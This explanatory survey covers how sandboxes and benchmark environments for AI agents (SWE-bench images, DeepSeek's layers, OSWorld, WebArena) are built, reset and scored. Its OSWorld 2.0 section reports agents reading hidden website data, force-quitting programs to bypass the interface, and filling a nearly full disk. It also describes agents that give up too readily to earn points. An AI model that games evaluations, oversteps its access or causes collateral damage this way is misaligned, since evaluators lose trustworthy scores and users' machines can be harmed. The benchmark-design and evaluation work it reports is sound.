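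They then rescored finished solutions from AlgoTune, a benchmark that rewards faster programs. Under simple overcommitment, the score of an identical solution rose by an average of 77%, compared with a 4% fall under TideSand and a 1% rise in a second run with full reservations. The 77% average is very uncertain because it comes from 32 tasks and has a standard deviation of 278 percentage points. The drop in standard deviation to 14 points under TideSand is stronger evidence.

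The experiments don't show how DSec would have performed, because the simple system copied DSec's rule for admitting environments but not its separation of urgent and background work. But the 17.3% slowdown that remained in DeepSeek's chess test, which Huang and colleagues call tolerable, would exceed the 10% limit in TideSand's test. Holding back responses would also suit that chess program poorly if its clock kept running during the delay. TideSand's tests used a single machine without graphics processors, and the system can't yet stop environments from competing for memory bandwidth.

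### OpenAI's design

In a 2026 talk, Bhardwaj of OpenAI explained how to design a cloud of agent environments for products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The talk's reasoning is useful, but it can't confirm DeepSeek's results because it gives no figures for OpenAI's own system.

Bhardwaj recommends starting with microVMs because, in his experience, teams try lighter methods first and then find that their agents need a complete Linux machine. He argues that engineers can fix slow performance later, whereas a company can permanently lose its users' trust after a security breach. DeepSeek also uses microVMs for risky work, but it runs software-engineering tasks in containers because more containers fit on a machine. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a host can't take memory back from a microVM and has to wait for the microVM to return it.

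In this design, each environment is assigned to a machine in two steps. A central program first selects a group of machines that is lightly loaded and close to the harness, which keeps each command fast. A scheduler within that group then selects a healthy machine with spare capacity. If the environment starts from a snapshot made of several layers, the scheduler prefers the machine that already stores most of them. DeepSeek's engine first selects at random and doesn't look for stored images. One likely reason is that most of its images serve only a few environments, so a suitable copy would rarely be nearby.

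Bhardwaj also puts more emphasis on recovering from the loss of a machine. DeepSeek keeps a paused container's memory on one host's disk, so the container can't be resumed if that host fails. In Bhardwaj's design, the platform saves the changed parts of the environment's disk to cloud storage, either continuously or when the harness requests it, so it can rebuild the environment on another machine.

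Saving on request can return control to the harness before the upload finishes, so the agent doesn't have to wait. But if the machine fails during the upload, the harness may treat the snapshot as saved when no complete copy exists anywhere else. These snapshots also contain only the disk, so an open Python session would not survive a move to another machine.

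## How are environments for coding tasks built and stored?

Before a platform can start the date-repair environment, somebody has to build its image. An image for a repository task needs the project's code at one commit (a version saved in Git), compatible versions of the packages it uses, and a command that runs the tests. The tests can be in the image or be added after the agent finishes.

Fetching the code takes one Git command, but getting the right packages can be difficult. Some tasks in SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, go back to 2015. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has published ready-made images for SWE-bench, gives the example of a task that needs Python 3.5 and version 10 of the package installer pip. Pip 10 crashes when given the setting that turns off the cache in modern versions.

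Python also has to load the project from the folder that the agent edits. An ordinary installation would make it load a separate copy, so the tests would run the old code. SWE-bench therefore installs each project in "editable" mode. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark of removing obsolete code, gives a similar instruction to the agents that build its environments. In C and C++, an edit has no effect until the program is recompiled, so *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of tasks in many languages, adds commands to recompile it before the tests run.

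### How SWE-bench came to use an image for each task

SWE-bench originally used conda, which installs a chosen version of Python and its packages, without containers. In April 2024 its developers specified the package versions explicitly, but results still varied with the user's computer and settings. On 27 June 2024 they switched to a Docker image for each task. The reference solutions then passed on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks, according to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024).

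SWE-bench builds these images in three stages. A base image contains Linux and conda. About 60 environment images add a Python version and the packages that many tasks share. An instance image then adds the code for one task. By default, the software keeps only the base and environment images, which take up about 100 GB, and rebuilds the instance images for each evaluation. Keeping all the images takes about 2,000 GB, according to the developers.

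Epoch AI calculated a much lower total. The image sizes add up to 3,129 GiB, but Docker stores a layer only once even if many images use it, so the images need 684 GiB. Epoch AI then reduced this to 67 GiB, mainly by moving data into shared layers. The original build scripts downloaded a project's complete history separately for each task. Sharing that download cut the top layer of one Django task from 330 MB to 40 MB, and SWE-bench has 850 Django tasks.

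Publishing finished images also makes results easier to reproduce. Most of the build scripts don't specify exact package versions, so the same script can produce a different image a year later, or fail because a package is no longer available. Epoch AI could not build four of the images.

Professional engineers wrote the build instructions for *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) by hand, and the reference tests had to pass several times in a row. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it considered increasingly contaminated, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

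Other recent benchmarks spread the work of building an image across several tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* prepares one base image per programming language and works out the installation once per repository. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, use one offline image with fixed package versions for 20 consecutive change requests to a project, so 5,600 requests need 280 images. They accept an image only if the developers' own changes pass every hidden test after each request.

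### Terminal-Bench's task folders

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work beyond repairing repositories. Merrill and Shaw (2025) released its second version together with Harbor, a framework for running such tasks. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a settings file, a reference solution, tests, and a subfolder that defines the environment. The subfolder usually contains a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, but the settings file can name a prebuilt image instead.

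Harbor keeps a task's build files in a separate subfolder. In the original Terminal-Bench format, they were mixed in with the task's other files, and task authors sometimes copied the tests into the image by accident. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* gives this as one reason for the subfolder. Harbor copies the tests into the container only when they are needed.

In version 3.0, Terminal-Bench moved the tests to a second container. When the agent finishes, Harbor copies the agent's results, such as source code or a database file, to the test container. If someone later corrects a faulty test, Harbor can regrade the saved results without running the agent again.

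Terminal-Bench's version number, currently 4.0, shows what kind of change was made. A change to the agent's environment raises the first number, and every agent must repeat the affected tasks. A change to the tests raises the second number and requires only regrading. Smaller corrections raise the third number, and old results remain valid. Version 4.0 changed the processor, memory and time limits and removed eight tasks, so it required new runs.

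Most agents need their own software in the container. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which also runs on Harbor, had to install Claude Code, Codex and other agents, along with their dependencies, in each task's container. Harbor's own agent needs only a working shell.

### One image for every task

Task images take up a lot of storage when tasks share little. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections. At the other extreme, LLM-in-Sandbox, presented in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses a single image for all tasks.

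| Collection | Tasks | Storage | Use of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | About 2,400 | 6 TB | One per task |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 295 GB | Several tasks share one |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 100 GB | Recreated bugs share images |
| LLM-in-Sandbox | Any number | About 1.1 GB | One for all tasks |

Such totals are only roughly comparable. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI calculated 189 GiB, Cheng and colleagues list 257 GB, and Yuan and colleagues list 605 GB. The higher totals probably count some shared layers more than once.

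The image for LLM-in-Sandbox contains Linux, Python and common scientific packages, and the model installs anything else during the task. In one chemistry task, the model first installed a package that didn't work because of a version conflict. It then installed Java and a different program, and obtained the first molecular structure on its eighteenth turn. An image prepared for this task would have already included the right program.

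Every new attempt in such a bare environment has to install its packages again, and it may get different versions. The environment also needs network access, so a model could search for the answers to test problems. Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems to make the answers harder to find. Weaker models may not work well in a bare environment. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 46.0% in mathematics without a sandbox and 32.5% with one, and it rarely downloaded anything.

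Cheng and colleagues tested the idea mainly on mathematics, science, long documents and following instructions. These tasks don't depend on an old version of a particular project, so the 1.1 GB image cannot directly replace SWE-Gym's 6 TB. An agent could start a repository task from a shared image, but it would have to recreate the project's setup before beginning the repair.

### DeepSeek's separate layers

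DeepSeek stores prepared environments but divides them into parts that it can update separately. Huang and colleagues describe a base image with the operating system and programming language, a workspace with the task's code and packages, and toolkits such as the agent's harness. In one week, the container platform used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, while the microVMs used only two base images and 53,590 workspaces. The platform also had 103 toolkits.

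Suppose an operator has 1,000 tasks, each with its own image containing the same three tools. If each tool is upgraded once, at different times, the operator has to rebuild all 1,000 images three times, for a total of 3,000 rebuilds. With separate layers, the operator builds only three new layers, one per upgrade. In general, $k$ tool upgrades across $N$ tasks require up to $k \times N$ rebuilds with combined images and $k$ with separate layers. Likewise, if 400 tasks use the same version of Linux as their base, a security fix requires one new layer instead of 400 new images. The operator still has to check that the tasks work with the new version.

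DeepSeek stacks these parts as an overlay, with the base at the bottom, then the workspace, the toolkits and the agent's writable layer. Connecting a host folder to the container in the usual way would hide any files already at that location, and a read-only folder would not work for tools that need to write to their own folders. The overlay avoids both problems and took only 30 lines of new code in Docker.

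The layers are compressed, but the kernel can unpack only the parts of a file that a program reads. This explains most of the time difference in the earlier experiment, which took 45 minutes with mounted layers and 79 minutes with archives. The archives also caused about 5.5 times as much writing to disk. Peak processor use was higher with the layers because more environments reached the working stage at the same time.

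### SWE-MiniSandbox: private folders instead of containers

Yuan and colleagues built SWE-MiniSandbox to train coding agents on machines where users can't run containers. It gives each task a private folder and its own namespace, and uses the Linux command chroot to make the folder look like the whole disk. The folder contains the project and a small Python environment, typically about 100 MB, while the tasks share the main Python installations.

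The system builds these Python environments in advance and stores them as compressed archives. The paper reports that they take up 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 605 GB for container images, and 13.5 GB for SWE-smith, compared with 295 GB. The SWE-smith comparison may be too favourable because it counts all 50,000 tasks, although only about 20,000 worked with the default installation commands and the rest were not used in training.

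Unlike DeepSeek's layers, the archives have to be unpacked for every environment, so the system limits how many it unpacks at once. This works well until one machine is overloaded.

| Environments at once | Machines | Preparation, containers | Preparation, MiniSandbox | Whole rollout, containers | Whole rollout, MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 66.8 s | 11.2 s | 349.7 s | 227.9 s |
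| 128 | 1 | 87.5 s | 20.1 s | 361.1 s | 235.6 s |
| 256 | 1 | 123.8 s | 116.3 s | 430.8 s | 550.8 s |
| 256 | 2 | 113.7 s | 20.7 s | 415.7 s | 259.4 s |

With 256 environments on one machine, preparation was hardly faster than with containers, and the whole rollout was slower. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to competition for the machine's disk and processors. The containers ran on a separate server, so they didn't compete with the training software in the same way.

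The researchers trained three small models with each method and got similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, using the official container software for testing. The models scored 9.2, 11.8 and 16.8% when trained with MiniSandbox, and 8.6, 12.4 and 16.4% when trained with containers. Each difference is two or three of the 500 tasks.

MiniSandbox is less reliable for scoring. When MiniSandbox and the official software graded the same solutions from two models, MiniSandbox passed 7 of one model's solutions and 11 of the other's that the official software rejected. It never rejected a solution that the official software passed. The researchers had counted nine tasks as passed because they couldn't get the tests to work, and had removed failing tests from some others. They estimate that this can change a score by up to three percentage points.

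MiniSandbox isolates programs less strongly than a container does. It doesn't set up the Linux feature that limits a container's memory and processor use, so one runaway program could slow down other rollouts. Its network controls are less flexible, and it runs only on Linux. Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for potentially malicious code or for tasks that change the kernel. They suggest keeping containers for tasks that need them and using private folders for the rest.

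### Environments built by agents

Building environments by hand is too slow for the amount of training that companies now do. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used agents to build 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 repositories. The team started with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. All the pull requests it used included tests, and most came with a description of the problem.

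For each pull request, a language model separates the new tests from the fix. An agent adds the tests to the old code, installs the necessary packages, and writes a script that runs the tests. The agent can switch the repository between the broken and repaired versions, and the script has to fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. If it doesn't, the agent tries again, for up to 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

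A script can meet this condition without running the project. For the date-repair task, it could search the source file for the line that the developers added. It would then reject a correct repair with different wording and accept a faulty one that contained the line. As a second check, a language model therefore reads each script and rejects any that only match text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the second check.

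Some faulty environments still get through. Chen and colleagues found unclear task descriptions, images that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that didn't match the task. They built another agent to find such problems, but it agreed with human judgements only 78.7% of the time.

Other projects check different things. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) rebuilds the image from scratch and has the test program list the tests twice. This finds missing packages, but it doesn't run the tests, so a test that needs a database is listed even if there isn't one. *EnvAgent* (2026), which builds environments for scientific software, checks the files, the package versions and a few basic functions.

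An agent usually tries several installation commands before it finds ones that work, and packages left over from failed attempts can make an incomplete setup recipe appear to succeed. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) lets its agent make quick repairs in a running container, but accepts the result only after repeating the whole setup in an empty one.

DeepSeek's agents build environments on the same platform that later runs them. At any point, the agent can save its disk changes as a new layer, and other rollouts can start from that layer. The layer can also include files that a later agent shouldn't see. For example, the building agent needs the correct solution to check the tests for the date-repair task, and a copy might remain in a temporary folder or in a compiled file that Python created when the tests ran.

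Huang and colleagues therefore remove leftover build data before saving the layer, and use separate accounts for building environments and for running tasks in them. An image with the complete Git history may also contain the developers' later fix, so *PROBE* (2026), a bug-finding benchmark, removes the link to that history when it builds its images.

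## How does OSWorld set up, reset and score a desktop?

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that prepares the starting state of desktop tasks and checks their results inside virtual machines. The starting state includes open programs, the arrangement of their windows and the position of the cursor, as well as files. The result may be a spreadsheet, a changed browser setting or an unsent email draft. Coding tasks, by contrast, start from a set of files, and their tests mostly check files.

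Most of OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the email program Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP. The researchers preferred virtual machines to containers because a virtual machine can run Windows as well as Linux. They adapted 43 tasks for Windows, but users need their own licence to run them.

### A bookkeeping task from start to finish

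One task asks the agent to update a spreadsheet of personal expenses from a folder of receipts. A configuration file lists the instruction, the files to download, the program to open and the way to check the result. A program on the host reads the configuration file, and the attempt then goes through seven steps:

1. **Restore the machine.** The host starts the VM and returns it to a saved snapshot, which contains the operating system, the installed programs and their settings.
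2. **Add the files.** The host downloads the spreadsheet and the pictures of the receipts, then copies them to the VM's desktop.
3. **Open the program.** The environment opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice. Some tasks need further commands at this point, such as moving to the fifth page of a presentation.
4. **Show the screen.** The agent receives a screenshot of the whole desktop, by default 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. It can also receive the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen that programs such as screen readers use.
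5. **Carry out the action.** The agent replies with a line or more of Python code that clicks at a position, types text or presses keys. The environment runs the code in the VM and returns a new screenshot. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.
6. **Save the result.** The environment brings the spreadsheet's window to the front and saves the file.
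7. **Compare.** The host fetches the agent's spreadsheet and a correct reference copy, and a script compares selected cells. The script allows some differences between them.

OSWorld scores each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure, with fractions for partial success on some tasks. Before the next attempt, it restores the snapshot and repeats the setup.

OSWorld uses configuration files to set up its tasks instead of storing a separate snapshot for each one, with the spreadsheet already open. Xie and colleagues decided against separate snapshots because each would have taken up gigabytes, much of it hardware state irrelevant to the task. At 4 GB each, for example, the benchmark's 302 starting states would need about 1.2 TB. Configuration files take up almost no space, but the environment has to rebuild part of the starting state for every attempt, and any of the downloads or commands can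 fail.

Even small differences in the starting state can affect the score. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded 50.79% of the time. When they moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with unrelated programs, its success rate fell to between 15% and 37%. For this agent, a reset that restored every file but got the window size wrong would have changed the result. The agent was weak by today's standards, and a newer one might simply enlarge the window.

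### How the evaluators find the answer

A script can compare two spreadsheets fairly easily, but many desktop tasks leave no file behind. Each program needs its own kind of check.

| Program | Where the evaluator looks |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The saved document, which it compares with a reference or checks for particular settings |
| Chrome | The running browser, through an automation tool, or stored data such as cookies |
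| Thunderbird | The mail profile on the disk, or the accessibility tree for an unsent message |
| VLC, a media player | The player's built-in web interface, its settings file or the finished video |
| VS Code, a code editor | The settings file, or an extension written for the benchmark that reads the editor's internal state |
| GIMP | The finished image or the program's settings files |

If a task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies, for instance, the evaluator reads the browser's cookie data and checks that none from Amazon remain. When the correct answer changes over time, such as a scientific paper's citation count, the evaluator looks up the current value at the end of the attempt.

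Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature that the program doesn't have. The agent gets the point only if it declares the task impossible. This checks whether an agent can tell when a task is impossible, but it also rewards giving up. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input in the original results. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up too readily and earned points for it.

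OSWorld has 369 Ubuntu tasks, 302 starting states and 134 evaluation scripts. Nine computer science students spent more than three months and about 1,800 hours building it. They spent 650 hours on the 268 tasks that use one program (about 2.4 hours each), 750 hours on the 101 tasks that use several (about 7.4 hours each), and 400 hours on double-checking. Designing the check for a task took about two hours, twice as long as designing its starting state. Two other authors then attempted each task to find unclear instructions and faulty checks.

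### What went wrong after release

Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld repaired them. About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs, and the group concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had imagined.

Live websites, which a snapshot can't restore, caused many of the problems. Some shopping sites blocked the agents as bots or asked them to solve CAPTCHAs. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a table, which changed a task that relied on it. Other sites changed their page structure, which broke evaluators that looked for an answer in a particular part of the page.

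XLANG Lab sent some traffic through proxy servers, replaced heavily protected sites with similar ones, and checked web addresses instead of page structure where it could. It also extended the range of booking dates from four months to more than eight. None of these repairs is permanent, since the sites can change again. The lab marked the tasks most likely to break and began building its own simulated pages.

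Other failures happened inside the VM. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy a picture to the cursor's position in a text document. The setup program opens the document and presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line. This works only if LibreOffice has finished loading and the cursor is on the first line. The command that opened files used to return immediately, so the key presses could arrive before the document was ready. The cursor would then start in the wrong place, and the agent could fail the task even if it did what the user asked.

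The repaired command waits until the file is open. XLANG Lab also adjusted the pauses between commands for different types of cloud machine, because a pause long enough on a fast machine may be too short on a slow one.

Google Drive temporarily blocked all downloads of OSWorld's task files when too many people downloaded them, which disrupted evaluations. The OSWorld group then moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

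Many of the remaining repairs were to evaluators that rejected correct answers. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs at once also double-spaces the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time leaves that line unchanged. Both results follow the instruction, so the evaluator needs to accept either. Another task is to join two tables, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second header row. Some agents also completed tasks that had been labeled impossible, for example by installing an extension in VS Code.

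For OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab mostly changed the evaluators rather than the instructions, to keep new scores roughly comparable with old ones. A higher score on OSWorld-Verified than on the original can still come partly from fairer grading.

### From one computer to 50 cloud machines

The first version of OSWorld ran in VMware, a commercial program for running virtual machines (VMs), on the user's computer. The VMs used much of the computer's capacity and took a long time to complete the tasks. VMware also became harder to download after Broadcom bought it.

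OSWorld added a Docker-based version in the summer of 2024. A Docker container runs QEMU, which runs the desktop VM. The container mainly makes the VM easier to install and copy. One server could run 8 or even 16 desktops at once, depending on its processors and memory.

*Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a Windows benchmark built on OSWorld's framework, avoided this limit by spreading the tasks over many cloud machines. According to XLANG Lab, this cut a full evaluation from more than ten hours to about 20 minutes. XLANG Lab then adopted the same approach on Amazon's cloud, where it can run up to 50 environments in parallel, each handling seven or eight of the 369 tasks.

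Moving to the cloud added a delay, because a new Amazon machine loads its disk's data only when it is needed. LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time, so a setup command that allowed only a few seconds for it to load would have run far too early. XLANG Lab fixed this by cutting the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusting the disk's speed settings, which also lowered the cost.

Shared cloud machines also make results easier to compare. XLANG Lab had found that scores could depend on the performance of the computer running the test. Some users had also changed the tasks without reporting it, either to correct them or to get higher scores. The group now normally runs an agent itself before listing it on the verified leaderboard, although trusted institutions can submit their own records.

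### Why OSWorld 2.0 runs its own websites

By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but a typical task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that high scores on such short tasks reveal little about whether an agent can finish a long one. The new benchmark's 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Agents average more than 250 steps on them, compared with about 30 on the original tasks.

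One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the rules in a guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges at a bank and fill in an old-fashioned claims website. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email can arrive that changes what it has to submit.

Names, dates and amounts have to agree across the email account, the bank and the earlier claim. Real websites couldn't provide this reliably, so the benchmark uses 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, including MailHub for email, TeamChat for workplace chat and VaultBank for banking. Most have invented names so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail by mistake.

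Restoring only the VM would leave the previous agent's expense claim on the website, so the websites need a reset of their own.

Each website keeps its records, such as the messages in an inbox, as structured text. Before an attempt, the setup program writes the starting records and launches the website in a container. A cookie in the agent's browser identifies whose records to show, so several agents can use the same website at once without seeing one another's changes. Uploaded files are stored under the same identity, and a reset can delete them with the records. At the end of the attempt, the evaluator reads the records and uploaded files directly.

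This avoids layout changes and robot checks on the websites that hold the task's information. Agents can still search the open web, though, so their environment isn't completely fixed.

### Messages and a simulated user

In ten of the tasks, new information arrives during the attempt. In one, the agent fills in a purchase order according to rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. Later messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the beginning will submit the wrong order.

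The starting state of such a task includes future events, so a reset has to remove the messages delivered in the previous attempt and prepare to deliver them again. Timing also matters, because a message that always arrived after ten minutes might reach a fast agent after it had submitted the order and a slow one while it was still reading the rules.

Six tasks also test whether the agent asks for help when something is missing. A language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts prepared for the task. In a visa task, for example, a financial certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should point out the shortfall and ask for a new certificate before submitting the application.

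The simulated user is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers found all of its answers reasonable in a test covering 20 intermediate states in each of 20 tasks. A reset can give the simulated user the same facts each time, but the model may word its answers differently from one attempt to the next.

Other tasks depend on how quickly the agent reacts. On a hotel-booking site, the agent has to close an advertisement that moves around the screen, which a person can do easily. The agent receives a screenshot, locates the button and clicks, but by then the advertisement has moved, because the environment keeps running while the model computes its next action, as a real computer would.

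### About 27 checks for each task

OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27.25 separate points in the final state of each task, because a single pass-or-fail result would not distinguish an agent that makes one mistake in an hour-long task from one that does nothing. The agent can complete these points in any order, since the evaluator checks only the result.

The benchmark has two scores. The partial score gives an agent credit for the points it got right. The stricter score counts a task only if every check passes, according to Epoch AI. At release, the best agent had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

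Scripts do most of the checking. A language model judges what scripts can't easily check, such as whether an email suits the situation, by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. On states taken from 20 tasks, the chosen model agreed with human reviewers 98.5% of the time.

Detailed checks can still miss a requirement of the task. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the stops along the way, a driving route could pass. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues looked for such gaps by having a coding agent write tests for each evaluator, two people complete each task by hand, and several frontier agents attempt it.

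Agents also found ways around the intended work. The researchers examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about 14%, the agent read hidden data from a program or website, and in about a third it bypassed the visible interface, for instance by force-quitting a program or changing system settings. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the self-hosted websites over time. Access to a website's internal records helps the evaluator, but an agent that reached them could find information it was supposed to gather through the interface.

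The final state of a task can also look right even if the agent has damaged something else. A separate set of eight safety checks, used on some tasks, tests for problems such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and excessive disk use. In one attempt, an agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which left the machine with no free space.

Each release of OSWorld 2.0 uses fixed versions of the tasks, website code, evaluation software and VM images, to avoid the confusion over different versions of the original benchmark. The researchers correct mistakes in a new release and leave the old one unchanged. They advise comparing scores only within the same release.

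### The scores so far

The results below come from the original papers and two leaderboards. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies that benchmark's official results. The *OSWorld 2.0* page lists results for the newer benchmark and is published by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark's development.

| Date | Benchmark | Agent | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
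| April 2024 | OSWorld | GPT-4, using a text description of the screen | 15 | 12.24% |
| July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 500 | 20.6% |
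| Later in 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 44.3% |

Better models are only part of the reason scores rose from 12.24% to 86.0%. Newer agents also get more steps, which can make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Repairs to the tasks probably helped too. The improvement is even larger for models that work from screenshots, as the later models in the table do. The original paper's 12.24% came from a model that read a text description of the screen, and no model using screenshots alone scored more than 5.8%.

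The agent Intelligence-Indeed has the highest score on Yutori's full list, 90.2%. It can also run code directly, so its score doesn't measure mouse and keyboard use alone. Most of the results come from a single run. The small model Holo3, one of the few tested twice, had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between leading models may just be variation between runs.

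These scores are well above the 72.36% that people achieved in the original study. Those participants were computer science students who had not used the programs before, and they took the test before the repairs. An experienced office worker might do considerably better. Scores this high leave limited room for OSWorld-Verified to distinguish the best agents.

OSWorld 2.0 leaves models more room to improve. No model in the researchers' plot of success by task length completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. But a full test is expensive. The best result at release cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108.

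The 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 is only a rough guide to how much agents have improved since then. Snorkel AI lists another run of the same model, with the same effort and tool settings, at 31.4%. A different release of the benchmark or a different number of scored tasks might explain part of the gap. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives the exact figure of 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does.

The list also has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They hold the top two places on Agents' Last Exam, another computer-use benchmark that Snorkel AI tracks, so the best agents available in December 2026 may well complete more than 44.3% of OSWorld 2.0.

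## How are websites reset for browser agents?

A browser keeps its cookies, history and saved logins in a folder called a profile, and a platform can reset the browser by deleting that folder. This doesn't undo changes to the websites themselves. If an agent orders shampoo, the order stays in the shop's database, and the next agent to log in to the same account will find it.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) introduced 812 browser tasks, including one to find out when the user last bought shampoo. A shampoo order left over from an earlier task would change the correct answer. Benchmark developers mainly avoid this problem by using live websites and limiting what the agent changes, replaying recorded pages, or running their own copies of websites and resetting the databases.

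| | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites | Highest, including logins and robot checks | Low, because sites change and testers can't reset them | No websites to host, but tasks need regular repair |
| Recorded pages | Real pages, but mainly what somebody opened during recording | High, because every run starts from the same file | Low |
| Self-hosted copies | Working websites with sample data, but only a few of them | High, if the database is reset | Often gigabytes of storage and memory per copy |

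### Live websites

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 144 real websites, with tasks such as buying goods and applying for jobs. A person first completes each task and identifies the request that makes it final. When an agent sends a matching request, the test software records its contents and blocks it, so the agent doesn't place a real order. A language model then compares the agent's attempt with the person's. In a check of all 153 tasks, the software blocked the final request every time and never interfered with ordinary navigation.

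Everything before that request still reaches the website, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that involve earlier irreversible changes. Smaller changes could remain, such as an item in the cart of an account that the next agent also uses.

*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several live websites, excludes tasks that require making purchases or sending emails. Its tasks avoid fixed dates and exact values where possible, but its developers still expect scores to drift as the sites change.

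Such changes are common. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which 12% of sampled tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark expired within a year. Of the 100 live-web tasks used in *WebFovea* (2026), 13 had reference answers that no longer matched the website or relied on a different definition, and another 16 involved sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach. Removing such tasks makes results harder to compare. *Back to Basics* (2026) dropped 20 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web because nine websites blocked its agent, and it warns against comparing its scores with those on the full set.

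*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 failed attempts on each of two benchmarks, AssistantBench and WebArena. Broken tasks caused five of the failures on AssistantBench, which uses the live web, and none on WebArena. But in five of the WebArena failures, the evaluator had rejected a correct result, so a stable website doesn't guarantee a correct score.

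### Recorded pages

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2025) uses web archives, which store a page's text, scripts and images along with the server's replies. During a test, a replay program answers the browser's requests from the archive. Each run gets its own copy, and nothing the agent does reaches the real website. To add a website, the developers only have to record it.

The replay program shows an error if the agent opens something the recording doesn't contain. The recorded pages also have no working shop behind them, so an agent can't place an order and later find it in the order history. The tasks are therefore short, such as picking a date or moving a slider. Websites that block bots are often impossible to record.

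Agents can also score differently on recorded pages than on live ones. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same search tasks online and with stored pages, and found that results depended substantially on what information the agent could reach and in what form.

### WebArena's working copies

WebArena has four main websites: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a GitLab site for sharing code. They run open-source software with data taken largely from real websites. The shop has about 90,000 products. An agent can place an order, and the evaluator can check that the order exists.

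Each website has its own Docker image, which includes the database. To reset a website, the operator stops and deletes its container, then starts a new one from the original image. Deleting the old container also removes any orders, posts and accounts the agent created. According to Zhou and colleagues, a reset takes between a few seconds and one minute, depending on the website. Tasks that only look up information don't need a reset.

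Test software doesn't always reset websites after a task changes them. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a framework that resets WebArena only between agents. Within one agent's run, it runs tasks in a prescribed order so that one task's changes don't spoil another. This limits WebArena to two to four tasks at a time, although the framework can otherwise run up to 20 on a laptop. The order also can't protect against every unexpected change, such as an agent deleting the wrong post.

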